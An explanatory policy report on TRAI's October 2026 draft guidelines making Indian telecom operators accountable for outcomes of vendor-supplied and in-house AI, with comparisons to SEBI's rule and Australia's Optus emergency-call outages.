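# Telecom operators' accountability for vendor-supplied AI under TRAI's October 2026 draft guidelines

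## The draft guidelines and the companies they cover

On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on how telecom companies use artificial intelligence. The central rule would make companies that run telecom networks or provide telecom services accountable for the outcomes of the AI systems they use, whether they built a system themselves, obtained it from a vendor or combined the two, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that operators would be "directly answerable" for failures, including those of AI they buy from vendors. The rule is a proposal and is not yet binding.

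### The regulator, the operators and their suppliers

Two public bodies oversee Indian telecoms. The Department of Telecommunications, part of the Ministry of Communications, licenses companies and makes policy. TRAI, a separate statutory body, issues regulations and makes recommendations that the government may or may not take up. For example, *What's New* (2026), TRAI's running list of notices, includes amended regulations on consumer complaints from 2 November and recommendations on authorising satellite network providers from 5 November. TRAI calls the AI document "guidelines", so it is neither a regulation nor a recommendation. How far guidelines can bind a company is a separate legal question.

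According to EconoTimes, the draft covers licensed telecom service providers and companies authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand networks. It applies to them only if they use AI in their networks or services, or plan to. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* adds that the licence may come from either the colonial-era Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act of 2023, which is replacing it, so an older licence would not exempt an operator. The draft's formal term for these operators is "authorised entities".

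Press coverage has concentrated on the four big mobile operators: Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL. The wording appears to cover more companies. Internet service providers also hold telecom licences, and some companies run network infrastructure without selling to the public. If the final text keeps the scope that EconoTimes reports, a small broadband company would have the same basic duty to answer for a chatbot it bought as Jio would for the software that manages its national network.

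Operators already use AI in much of their daily work. Jio and Airtel use it to identify customers and prevent fraud, Free Press Journal reports. Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, gives the example of a system that predicts a sudden rise in mobile data traffic in one area, so that the operator can move capacity there in time. Other systems look for faults in equipment before customers lose service. Speakers at a session on telecom AI, summarised in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections*, cited operators' reports of blocking about 400 million spam calls a day. If one in ten thousand of those calls were legitimate, the filters would be blocking 40,000 genuine calls a day.

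Much of this technology comes from vendors, meaning outside companies whose equipment, software, models or services bring AI into an operator's business. Baburajan (2026) notes in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* that all four big operators work with several equipment suppliers, software developers, cloud providers and AI companies. Nokia and Ericsson, two of the largest makers of network equipment, are building AI into their products. Nokia has also introduced a platform with the chipmaker NVIDIA on which operators can build their own AI agents, programs that carry out network tasks. It is hard to say who built the resulting system, because the vendors supply the platform and the operator assembles the agent. Under the draft, the regulator would hold the operator responsible either way.

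The draft does not appear to cover vendors directly. According to EconoTimes, the covered entities are responsible for policy, oversight, record-keeping and reporting, and the press accounts mention no duty that a supplier would owe to TRAI. An equipment maker or cloud company without its own telecom licence or authorisation would encounter the guidelines only through its customers, when an operator asks for test results or help explaining a failure.

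### From the 2019 request to the 2026 draft

TRAI's work on AI began with a letter of 6 June 2019, in which the Department of Telecommunications asked for recommendations on how to carry out the 2018 national telecom policy's call for the use of AI and big data. TRAI published a consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), on 5 August 2022 and asked for comments by 16 September. The replies from Jio and the operators' association are dated November, so TRAI evidently allowed more time.

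Both replies urged TRAI to wait. The association, COAI (2022), argued that India needed a comprehensive law on personal data and a framework for non-personal data before anyone wrote rules for AI. Reliance Jio (2022) first wanted an advisory body to help each sector's regulators get developers of high-risk AI to adopt principles of responsible AI. Jio argued that TRAI should consider making recommendations only after that body and those principles existed.

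TRAI still sent the ministry its recommendations, under the same title, on 20 July 2023. According to Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession, TRAI proposed a regulatory framework for every sector of the economy, overseen by an independent statutory body called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. The framework would be based on risk, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses of AI that directly affect people. TRAI's chairman later said the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*.

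Meanwhile, a sub-committee on AI governance, set up in 2023, drafted national guidelines on AI, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the draft in early 2025. It drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The final guidelines are not specific to any sector. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes them as a mix of institutional design, voluntary measures and "techno-legal instruments". MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) recommends new institutions, including a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute responsible for research, draft standards and safety testing. This is a much softer approach than the statutory authority TRAI had asked for.

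These national guidelines were released on 5 November 2025, almost a year before TRAI produced its telecom version. Two Indian law firms, Khaitan & Co and AZB & Partners, gave that date in articles written within days of the release. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), a news agency report of TRAI's own announcement, gives February 2026 instead, probably because the government's Press Information Bureau published an explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), dated 15 February.

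TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, spoke about AI several times in 2026, and his emphasis changed over the year. On 12 January, at an event held by the software industry body Nasscom, he called for resilient AI infrastructure and "strong self-regulation", PTI's *AI Infra Resilience & Self-Regulation* reported. Nine days later, at an event on AI in telecoms, he described AI as a key enabler of the sector's next phase (TRAI, 2026). He also said at that event that transparency, accountability and human oversight were "indispensable" because automated decisions could affect millions of users, according to Outlook Business' *AI, Telecom Infra Vital For Each Other*.

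Speaking to COAI on 14 September, Lahoti was more specific. He told operators and technology companies to assess risks, log decisions, test models before deployment and keep human oversight of high-impact systems. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he also asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong decision and whether a service could continue if the AI behind it became unavailable. He said automation should not obscure accountability. Most of these points appeared in the draft six weeks later as proposed duties.

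TRAI had already proposed binding obligations for high-risk AI in 2023, so the 2026 draft is not simply a shift from self-regulation to rules. Digital Watch's summary describes TRAI's approach as tiered, with self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. The bigger change is that TRAI is now addressing operators, in the one sector it regulates, whereas in 2023 it asked the government to create an authority and a framework. TRAI presents the draft as a way to apply the national guidelines in that sector. IANS quotes the official purpose as "consistent and responsible implementation", and accountability is one of the national guidelines' seven principles.

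TRAI also gives reasons specific to telecoms. AI may make networks more efficient, but biased results, changes in a model's behaviour and deliberate attacks could weaken them, especially their critical components. The official statement stresses that many other activities depend on these networks, including public services, trade and emergency response.

### What operators would have to do

Under the draft, each operator would adopt an internal AI policy, approved by its board or an equivalent body, and review it at least once every financial year. The policy would classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk. A designated officer would approve each system before use, and the operator would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying one. People would oversee the systems in operation, and the operator would handle data securely and lawfully. A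 senior executive would lead an AI Governance and Safety Committee. The operator would record and investigate every AI incident, meaning a failure or harmful result of an AI system, and report critical or high-severity incidents to TRAI. It would record user complaints about harm from AI, and their outcomes, in a database separate from the one for incidents.

The accountability rule matters in practice because these duties would apply wherever a system came from. An operator would have to assess, approve and investigate a purchased system just as it would its own, often with much less knowledge of how it works.

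The list is also stricter than "self-regulation for low-risk uses" suggests. A designated officer would have to approve each AI system before use, even one in the lowest tier. But the logging of AI decisions, an item in Lahoti's September speech, seems to have been dropped or narrowed. EconoTimes, which has the fullest press account of the draft, mentions incident records but no general duty to log decisions. A decision log would be more useful than incident records to an operator trying to reconstruct what a vendor's product did on a particular night.

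The draft grades incidents as critical, high, moderate or low, but Free Press Journal notes that TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for these grades or set reporting deadlines. An operator therefore cannot tell whether an hour's outage in one district would count as "high" or "moderate", and so whether it would have to report the outage to TRAI. EconoTimes reports that the policy would be reviewed every year, while Kumar writes that the committee would review the AI systems themselves, which is a much larger job for a company with hundreds of them. It is also unclear who would keep the databases. Free Press Journal reports that the operators would, but EconoTimes mentions only "one central database" for incidents and another for harm to users. The draft does not estimate the cost of compliance.

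### Where the process stands in early December 2026

TRAI took comments until 27 November 2026, four weeks after publication. It sometimes extends such deadlines, and it extended the one for a draft audit manual on broadcasting systems on the day it released the AI draft. But as of 9 November, its list of notices showed no extension for the AI guidelines. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, still described the document as a draft on 24 November, and no final version was publicly known by early December.

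TRAI has not set a date for a decision. Its previous round on AI took just under a year from consultation paper to recommendations. This one could be faster because TRAI has already drafted the text and is consulting on a single sector, but it would still have to set the missing severity criteria and reporting deadlines before operators could comply. Operators have no duties under these guidelines until TRAI issues a final version, though a company signing a multi-year AI contract now has reason to plan for them.

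## Which AI counts as supplied by a vendor

An operator preparing for the draft needs a list of its AI systems, but press accounts give no definition for deciding which systems to include. TRAI has faced this problem before, and asked for "the most appropriate definition" of AI in the first question of its 2022 consultation, as Reliance Jio's reply shows.

Much of the difficulty in deciding what counts as AI comes from older automation. For years, mobile networks have used software called self-optimising networks to adjust settings such as antenna tilt and transmission power without an engineer's help. According to Digital Watch, the moderator of a TRAI session in February 2026 asked how AI differs from this software. Magnus Ewerbring, Ericsson's chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific, replied that AI analyses data more deeply and so achieves greater capacity and energy savings. That distinction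 is reasonable in engineering, but it would make a poor legal test because depth of analysis is a matter of degree.

The OECD's definition of AI would be easier to apply. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. That would include a model trained on traffic data but generally not software that follows rules an engineer wrote by hand. Without a test like this, each operator's board would in effect write its own definition into the AI policy it approves. Two operators running the same software could then treat it differently, one as high-risk AI and the other as ordinary automation that needs no approval.

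EconoTimes reports that the draft covers AI systems developed in-house, supplied by a vendor, or both. Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi news report, mentions only in-house and third-party systems, and describes companies as answerable for both the benefits and the risks of using them. The operator has the same duty in every case, so it gains nothing by disputing which category a system belongs to.

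The choice between "vendor" and "third party" could still matter in some cases. A government department or an open-source project is a third party, but neither is a vendor in the ordinary sense of a company that sells something. If the final text uses "vendor" and lists only three routes, an operator could argue that a free or government tool fits none of them.

### What operators buy

For most systems, the practical question is how much control the operator has over AI it must answer for. The table shows how much it usually has under five kinds of supply, though a contract can change any entry.

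| What the operator gets | Who can see the model | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature inside radio or core equipment | The vendor; the operator sees settings and performance data | The vendor, through software releases; the operator adjusts settings | The operator, if the vendor provides a switch |
| Packaged software on the operator's servers | The vendor; the operator sees inputs, results and logs | The vendor; the operator sets thresholds and may retrain it | The operator |
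| Model reached through a cloud interface | The company hosting it | The host; the operator changes only its own instructions and documents | Either |
| Managed service | The service vendor, or that vendor's own supplier | The service vendor, or that vendor's own supplier | The service vendor from day to day; the operator by withdrawing access |
| Open-weight model that the operator adapts | The operator, though usually without the training data | The operator | The operator |

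An off switch is of limited use when the AI sits inside network equipment. Ericsson's AI improves link adaptation, in which a base station adjusts how densely it packs data into a radio signal as reception changes. According to Digital Watch, Ewerbring put the gains at about 10% more effective capacity from the same spectrum and about 33% better energy efficiency, though these are the supplier's own figures. If the capacity figure is right, a cell running at 95% of its AI-assisted capacity would be about 4.5% over its limit with the feature off. The operator could still turn the feature off after a fault, but customers would notice during a busy evening.

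With packaged software, the vendor and operator often share responsibility for a result. A typical fraud detection product scores each phone number or transaction, and the operator decides what score triggers a block. When the product blocks an honest customer, the vendor's model may have scored the customer inaccurately, or the operator may have set the threshold too low. Retraining the model on the operator's own call records makes their responsibilities even harder to separate, and is probably the most common reason a system falls into the draft's mixed category.

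An operator can inspect less of a customer service chatbot built on a cloud model. The operator writes the instructions and supplies the documents about tariffs and refunds, but the model runs on another company's computers. If that company retires a version or changes the model's behaviour, the chatbot may start giving different answers even though the operator has changed nothing. The operator can disconnect the chatbot quickly if it has kept enough human staff to take the calls.

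Vendor-supplied AI is least visible in managed services, where the operator pays a vendor to run part of the network or a call centre and the vendor chooses its own tools. The operator may have bought "fault resolution within four hours" without knowing that the vendor now uses a model to prioritise faults.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for others to download. The operator can test and retrain it, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy the operator already has, so the operator has almost as much control over it as over an in-house system. But the operator may have no contract beyond a standard licence, and nobody may be obliged to answer its questions about the training data. The draft would also make the operator accountable for the model's flaws, including any that originated outside the company.

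### Deployments in India

In its press note on an industry event in January, TRAI (2026) said AI is used in Indian networks for predictive maintenance, traffic optimisation, analysing behaviour to prevent fraud, blocking spam, and tailoring mobile plans and offers to individual customers. It named no operator or supplier for any of these uses. Free Press Journal reported on Jio's and Airtel's fraud-prevention systems but did not name the makers of the software.

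Most of the operator-by-operator list in Baburajan's article covers what each company could do with AI. For example, Baburajan writes that AI could support fault detection and customer service at BSNL, which does not establish that BSNL runs such systems today.

TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, has twice said that operators' spam filters handle nearly 400 million calls or messages a day, in slightly different terms. In January, according to Outlook Business, he said operators' systems detect spam with AI and block it with blockchain. In February, according to the transcript published by Digital Watch, he credited AI and blockchain together and said operators were "flagging or blocking" that many suspected spam calls or messages.

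So the figure includes messages, as well as calls that still ring with a warning on the screen, although Digital Watch's own summary of the session presents it as a count of blocked calls. Applying an error rate to the 400 million would give the number of calls and messages wrongly flagged or blocked, and an unknown share of those would still have reached the customer. The blockchain part is a shared register of commercial senders and approved message templates, and it can stop an unregistered message without AI. The total is plausible, at roughly one item a day for every three of the 1.3 billion subscribers Lahoti cited. But neither version separates calls from messages, or items caught by AI from those caught by the register.

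The figure is also a poor guide to how much AI operators buy. When Airtel launched its spam filter in September 2024, it said its own data scientists had built it. If so, one of the largest AI systems in Indian telecoms counts as in-house, though an in-house filter may still run on a vendor's cloud or use a vendor's components.

Under a draft regulation from March 2026, people whose numbers an operator's AI flags as spam could be disconnected even if no subscriber had complained, according to PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026). They would lose all their connections, including ones never used for spam. COAI (2026), the operators' association, pointed TRAI to an alternative scheme that the industry had proposed on 27 March, which also relies on operators' AI detection. Both the regulator and the industry therefore want to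 give these systems a larger role. A filter that can cut off all of a customer's connections is hard to put in the low-risk tier, whether the operator or a vendor built it.

### Hard cases at the boundary

The draft's full title, as given by IANS, refers to AI "in telecommunication networks and provision of telecommunication services". EconoTimes uses the shorter phrase "in networks or services". Software that sorts job applications would probably fall outside both. AI used for billing is more likely to be covered, partly because an operator would have to weigh financial outcomes when it assigns a risk tier. Whether several other common arrangements are covered depends on what "use" means and whose use counts.

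A vendor can add AI to an operator's network through a routine software update. For example, an equipment maker's release might activate a model that puts radio units to sleep when it predicts low demand. The operator would then be using AI in its network, even if its staff were unaware of the change. It is less clear what the operator should have done beforehand, since the draft requires assessments before a system is modified as well as before it is deployed. Operators would be assessing systems constantly if every patch counted as a modification, but if no update counted, a vendor could replace an approved model with a very different one without a new assessment.

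TRAI could settle this with two definitions. An AI system would count as in use once it is active in the network, whoever activated it. A modification would be any change to the model, the data it relies on, or what it may do without a person's approval. Letting a model restart base stations on its own would then require a new assessment, while fixing a display error would not. The operator would still need some control over when updates arrive, which it would handle through purchasing and testing.

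An operator may buy a chatbot from an Indian software company that sends each question to a model run by a third company. The operator has no contract with the third company and may not know its name. The operator would still clearly be using AI in its services, because the chatbot talks to its customers, and the accountability rule as reported has no exception for components from indirect suppliers. It is unclear whether the chatbot and the model count as one system or two. If they count as one, the operator approves the chatbot once and might learn of a change of model only after something goes wrong. If the model counts as a separate system, it could need approval again in each product that uses it.

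The simplest wording would treat the product as one system, "including components from other suppliers", and count replacing its main model as a modification. The wording will matter more if operators start buying AI through marketplaces. Digital Watch reports that at the February session, Shantigram Jagannath of Tejas Networks, an Indian equipment maker, proposed a kind of app store for telecom platforms, where developers could upload simple AI models. An operator using such a store might have one contract with the platform but use models from dozens of developers.

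**An assistant bundled with a mobile plan.** In 2025 Airtel began offering its customers a free subscription to the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search assistant, and Jio began offering eligible customers Google's Gemini. The customer uses the assistant, which runs on its maker's servers and would work equally well over a rival's network. Going by the draft's title, this is probably not the "provision of telecommunication services", so the operator would not be accountable if the assistant gave a wrong answer about, say, a medicine.

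The looser phrase "networks or services" could cover a bundled subscription, which is a service in everyday language. The draft also calls for a database of reports of AI-related harm to telecom users, and a subscriber who got the assistant from Jio may well complain to Jio. TRAI could exclude "products that the operator resells and that play no part in providing telecom services". The exclusion should no longer apply once the operator connects the assistant to its own systems, because an assistant that can change a customer's tariff or explain a bill is doing the operator's work.

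**A government tool.** The Department of Telecommunications has developed an AI-based indicator of the fraud risk of mobile numbers, and payment companies including PhonePe and Paytm use it to stop suspicious transactions. If an operator suspended a number because of a bad score from this tool, the suspension would be the operator's own decision, even though the model came from a government department rather than a vendor. The operator could not retrain the model and would probably have little chance to inspect it.

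Whether the operator counts as using AI here should depend on how much choice it has. An operator that decides to suspend every number above a certain score has made the score part of its service, but one carrying out a government order has made no such decision. The first operator could reasonably be held accountable for the threshold and the lack of a human check. The text could cover "acting on the output of an AI system run by another body, except where the law requires the action". In September, Lahoti said that automated risk classification needs suitable thresholds and review, and warned against wrongly identifying legitimate customers as harmful, The Pioneer reported.

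The same wording would help with spam. Calls cross networks, so Airtel's filter may flag a number that belongs to a Vodafone Idea customer. If Vodafone Idea then disconnects that customer under the March proposal, it will be acting on the output of a competitor's AI. Airtel would be accountable for the flag, but it is unclear whether Vodafone Idea would also have to assess a system it has never seen.

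When a fault is difficult, an operator may let an engineer from the equipment maker log in remotely. That engineer may now work with an AI agent that reads the alarms, proposes a repair and sometimes carries it out. If the engineer reads the proposal and types the command, a person has made the decision, and the AI looks more like a reference manual than part of the network. But if the agent itself changes the settings of live equipment, its mistake could take down service across a district. Yet on a literal reading of the draft, the vendor is the one using the agent, and vendors appear to have no duties.

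This case is likely to become more common. According to Digital Watch, Ericsson aims to reach the fourth of five levels of network autonomy defined by TM Forum, an industry association, by 2028, and the fifth level is meant for 6G. The words "by the operator or on its behalf" would make the rule cover the agent and the unseen tools inside managed services. But on their own, they would also cover a chatbot that a support engineer uses to tidy up an email. TRAI could limit them to AI that can change the network or read customers' data. The operator could check for this access itself, because it issues the login and decides what the login can reach.

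## What it means to be accountable for an AI system's outcomes

The draft would make operators accountable for what an AI system does once they are using it. Press accounts word that duty differently. EconoTimes reports that operators remain "accountable for system outcomes", while Hindustan Times reports that they answer for "anything that goes wrong" with the AI. The first wording is broader because it also covers harm from a system that works as intended. For example, a fraud filter may block one honest customer in ten thousand even when it is working exactly as its maker intended. Free Press Journal and Kumar also write of outcomes, so the broader wording is probably closer to TRAI's text.

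The wider version needs a limit. If a spam filter misses a scam call and the customer loses their savings, the loss is partly an outcome of the filter, but every filter misses some calls. An operator that had to account for each missed call separately might be better off with no filter. Holding the operator accountable for how often the filter misses, and for any sudden change in that rate, would be more workable.

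### Accountability, fault, cause and liability

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under the draft, the operator would be the actor and TRAI the forum. The draft extends this definition, because an operator would have to explain the behaviour of software that someone else wrote as well as its own conduct.

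A company can be accountable for an outcome without being at fault or owing anyone money. It is at fault if it took less care than it should have. It is causally responsible if something it did helped to bring about the outcome, even if it was not careless. Liability is an obligation to pay for a loss or make it good, and it depends on contracts and other law.

The company at fault for an outage can be different from the company whose customers lose service. In December 2018, a digital certificate expired in Ericsson software that ran part of the core network at O2 in Britain, SoftBank in Japan and several other operators. O2's customers lost mobile data for most of a day, and SoftBank's network was down for more than four hours. Ericsson apologised and named the expired certificate as the main cause.

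O2 and SoftBank contributed to the outage only by installing the software. It is hard to call them careless, since software that fails on a fixed date passes every test before that date, though a critic could say they relied too heavily on one supplier. The fault was mainly Ericsson's. Yet SoftBank had to report a serious accident to Japan's communications ministry, and O2 gave its customers two days' credit.

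That software was not AI, but a model can fail in a similar way. Suppose a vendor retrains a traffic management model and accidentally leaves out the data from festival nights. The operator tests the new version for a month, finds nothing wrong and approves it. During Durga Puja the model moves capacity away from central Kolkata, and calls fail for two hours. Kumar gives traffic management as an example of a system that could be high-risk, because one wrong decision could disrupt service across an area. The vendor made the mistake and may owe the operator money under their contract. But under the draft, the operator would have to record and investigate the failure, and report it to TRAI if it was serious enough, while the vendor would not have to explain anything to TRAI.

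The operator's possible defence depends on how strictly TRAI intends the rule. On a strict reading, the outage itself breaches the rule, so the month of testing is no defence. On a very mild reading, "accountable" means only that the operator must carry out the draft's other duties, such as assessments and incident reports.

An intermediate reading fits press descriptions of the draft better. Under this reading, the operator could not excuse itself by saying that the vendor built the model, but it could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model properly, kept people watching it and restored service quickly. The final text should make this explicit, because a company that expects punishment for every bad outcome has a reason to grade its incidents as minor.

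### Why the operator, and why not

The official statement reported by IANS promises more "clarity, predictability and accountability", but that does not explain why operators in particular should have the duty. The case for choosing them depends on several claims about their position.

Operators control how they deploy AI because they choose the product, decide which parts of the network it can reach, and set how much it may do before a person has to approve. The objection is that an operator can choose a model without understanding it. Nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision out of a large neural network, and often the vendor cannot explain the decision either.

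An operator that cannot predict a model's mistakes can still limit the damage. It can run new software in one city before the rest of the country, or keep the old system ready to take over. This control is a good reason to hold the operator accountable for how far a failure spreads, even when it could not have prevented the failure. The argument is weakest for managed services, where the operator may not know that the vendor is using AI.

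Operators also hold the authorisations, so TRAI can regulate them. That is a reason of convenience more than fairness for holding them accountable. The government could place duties on the makers of telecom AI by other means, even if TRAI could not do so through these guidelines. It has already required operators since 2021 to buy new network equipment from sources it trusts, and many kinds of telecom equipment need a government certificate before sale.

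Leaving vendors out would make shared defects harder to spot. If one vendor's update disrupted three networks, TRAI might receive three separate reports, each from an operator that had seen only its own part of the problem. The vendor, which could see the whole pattern, would have no duty to report it. The Pioneer reports that TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, warned in September against letting AI create "new single points of failure", and a model that several operators rely on could easily become one.

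The operator is also the company customers know. A customer whose number stops working calls Airtel or Jio, and has no reason to know who wrote the fraud model. Lahoti told the same audience that consumer trust depends partly on effective redress. It would be unreasonable to send customers to a foreign software company they have no contract with.

This is a strong argument for making operators handle complaints, but a weaker one for making them accountable for every outcome, because some of the people an AI system harms are not the operator's customers. A small business might lose orders because another network's filter labels its calls as spam. The business has no account with that network, and its own operator may be unable to correct the label.

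The case for holding operators accountable assumes that they have bargaining power over their vendors, and this is its most doubtful part. In theory, an accountable operator will demand better tests and fuller explanations from its vendors. Jio, with roughly half a billion subscribers, can probably get them. A broadband company with 20,000 customers buying a chatbot from a large cloud provider will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. Large operators' bargaining power is also limited, because India's private operators get most of their 5G radio equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and replacing a supplier's equipment across thousands of sites takes years.

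A common rule could help a little, because a vendor that gets the same request from every Indian customer may find it easier to prepare one standard set of test results. But the smallest operators would still be as accountable as the largest, with much less ability to get answers from vendors.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why bargaining with the immediate vendor may not be enough. AI services increasingly come from chains of companies, in which one supplies a model, another hosts it and a third builds the product. No single company controls the whole system, and the chain can change while the customer is using the service. Each company can usually see only a few links away, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The paper also notes that large providers can use their terms of service to push responsibility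 onto others.

An operator may not be able to explain everything its AI does. It may know that its chatbot misquoted a tariff but not that a company two links away in the supply chain had replaced the model the night before. TRAI can require the operator to explain the error, but the quality of the explanation will depend on information that other companies hold. This is a serious problem for the rule, though the situation would be worse if nobody had a duty to find out what happened.

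The best argument for the rule is that a regulator needs one company that cannot shift responsibility to another. After a failure, the operator may blame the software vendor, the vendor may blame the cloud host, and the host may say that the operator chose the wrong settings. Each may be partly right. If TRAI had to settle their dispute before requiring anyone to act, customers could wait months. Under the draft, it could immediately ask the operator to restore service and investigate.

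The usual objection to holding operators accountable is that vendors will take less care if operators answer for their mistakes. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For an error hidden in training data, that is usually the vendor.

Suppose, hypothetically, that extra testing would cost a vendor ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) a year and cut the annual chance of a serious outage from 5% to 1%. If an outage costs ₹100 crore, the testing prevents ₹4 crore in losses a year on average and is well worth doing. But if the vendor bears only a fifth of the cost of an outage, it spends ₹2 crore a year to save an average of ₹0.8 crore. On money alone, it would do the testing only if its share were above half.

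Vendors already do not answer to TRAI for their AI, so TRAI's rule would not create this problem. It might help, because an operator that expects questions from the regulator has more reason to make the vendor test its product or bear more of the loss. Whether the operator can get those terms into the contract again depends on its bargaining power.

The rule could also make AI look worse than the methods it replaces. Suppose an AI system prevents ten outages a year and causes one. The incident database will record only the one it caused. Jagran's account, in which companies answer for benefits as well as risks, suggests a partial remedy. Operators could report how often service failed before and after they introduced the AI. Without that comparison, a cautious board might keep an older system that fails more often.

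### Graded liability in the national guidelines

TRAI's draft takes a different approach to accountability from the India AI Governance Guidelines, which it is meant to apply. According to the Press Information Bureau, the national principle is that "AI developers and deployers should remain visible and accountable", with accountability depending on the function each performs, the risk of harm and due diligence. The national guidelines also recommend grading liability on the same basis, so a developer that hid a defect would bear more liability than an operator that had tested the product carefully.

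This system is still a recommendation. Khaitan & Co write that the committee behind the guidelines thought existing law could deal with a substantial portion of AI's risks. But the committee also recommended amending the Information Technology Act of 2000, partly to settle how liability should be divided. If TRAI finalises its rule before the Act is amended, operators will have a definite duty to the regulator while the vendors' share of liability remains unsettled.

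The two approaches are mostly compatible because TRAI's rule covers who must explain a failure to the regulator, while graded liability covers who should bear the loss. In the Kolkata example, the operator would report the outage and fix it. A court or arbitrator could later find that the vendor's training error was the main cause and make the vendor pay most of the cost. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that TRAI's rule would prevent this.

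TRAI's draft has three risk tiers and four levels of incident severity, but it does not appear to grade accountability by the operator's function. An operator that has retrained an open-weight model on its own servers would be as accountable as one whose managed-service vendor added a model without telling it. The rule as reported also does not include due diligence, although the assessments the draft requires would produce much of the evidence for it.

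TRAI could close most of this gap by keeping the operator accountable in every case but letting the consequences depend on how careful the operator was and how much control it had. A careful operator might only have to explain the failure and correct it, while one that had skipped its tests could face a harsher response, within the limits of TRAI's powers.

TRAI's approach would still leave out developers, although the national principle names them first. It is closer to an earlier version of that principle. The national guidelines adapted their seven principles from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India. That report placed accountability on the companies deploying AI, however autonomous the system. This makes sense for the Reserve Bank, which supervises banks but not their software suppliers, and TRAI is in much the same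 position with telecom operators and their vendors.

### SEBI's rule for securities firms

India already has a binding rule of this kind in the securities sector. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) amended its regulations on intermediaries such as stockbrokers and investment advisers. Any regulated firm that uses AI or machine-learning tools is now "solely responsible" for protecting investors' data, for the tools' output, and for complying with the law. This applies whether the firm designed the tools or obtained them from a technology company, and however much it uses them.

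The word "solely" in SEBI's regulation is stronger than anything in the press accounts of TRAI's draft. The regulation governs the firm's position before SEBI, so "solely" does not free the vendor of all responsibility, although a literal reading could suggest otherwise. A broker that pays for a vendor's mistake can still try to recover the money under its contract with the vendor.

TRAI's rule would also be wider because it covers outcomes rather than just outputs. An output is what a tool produces, such as a recommendation to buy a share or a fraud score for a phone number, and an outcome is what happens next. Suppose a model correctly predicts low demand at one radio site and switches it off, but a neighbouring site has already failed and a village loses service. TRAI's wording would clearly cover the outage, while a rule about outputs would leave more room for dispute because the prediction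 was correct.

SEBI's rule shows that an Indian regulator was willing to set aside the objection about bargaining power. The rule has no exemption even for an investment adviser who works alone and uses a product from a global software company. The comparison with telecoms is limited, however, because an adviser can read an AI recommendation before sending it to a client, while a model that adjusts a radio network may make thousands of small changes an hour, far too many for a person to approve. An operator has to supervise such a system by setting limits and watching the results, so it will more often find out about a bad decision after it has affected customers.

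SEBI made firms responsible and consulted on detailed guidelines for testing and governance four months later, in June 2025. TRAI is proposing the principle of responsibility and the procedures together, which at least gives operators some idea of how much care it will expect.

### The Optus emergency-call outages

A recent outage in Australia shows what can happen when an operator and a contractor both make mistakes. Early on 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, the country's second-largest mobile operator, stopped emergency calls from getting through in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. The fault lasted more than half a day and was harder to notice because ordinary calls still worked. Hundreds of emergency calls failed, and at least two people died in emergencies where callers could not get through on the Optus network.

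No AI was involved, but the division of work would be familiar to an Indian operator. Nokia was carrying out the upgrade as Optus's contractor. Kerry Schott, a company director who led an independent review for Optus's board, found a series of errors at both companies. Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia's team had used an outdated procedure. Both missed signs that emergency calls were failing. Optus also failed to respond effectively when customers rang to report the problem.

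Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, opened an investigation into Optus. The country's emergency-call rules place duties on telecom carriers and service providers, and Nokia was only a contractor. A Senate committee also held an inquiry, which could question people from any company but not impose a penalty. Optus therefore had to answer to the regulator for the whole failure, while Nokia faced public criticism and whatever Optus could claim under their contract.

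Optus was penalised for an earlier outage even though the trigger and the router settings involved came from other companies. In November 2023, an upgrade at an internet exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company, sent a large volume of changed routing information into the Optus network. About 90 of Optus's routers, running on their manufacturer's default safety settings, disconnected. ACMA found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach emergency services, and Optus paid a penalty of more than A$12 million in 2024.

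The cases support the claim that a regulator can act more easily when one company is accountable for the outcome. ACMA could investigate Optus without first working out Nokia's exact share of the blame. The cases give less support to the idea that accountability prevents failures. Less than a year after Optus paid a large penalty over failed emergency calls, the same service failed again, and this time the failure was linked to deaths. Optus's record shows that an operator can know it will be held accountable and still manage a contractor badly. One company's record cannot show that accountability fails to improve safety, however, and the second outage might have been worse without the lessons of the first.

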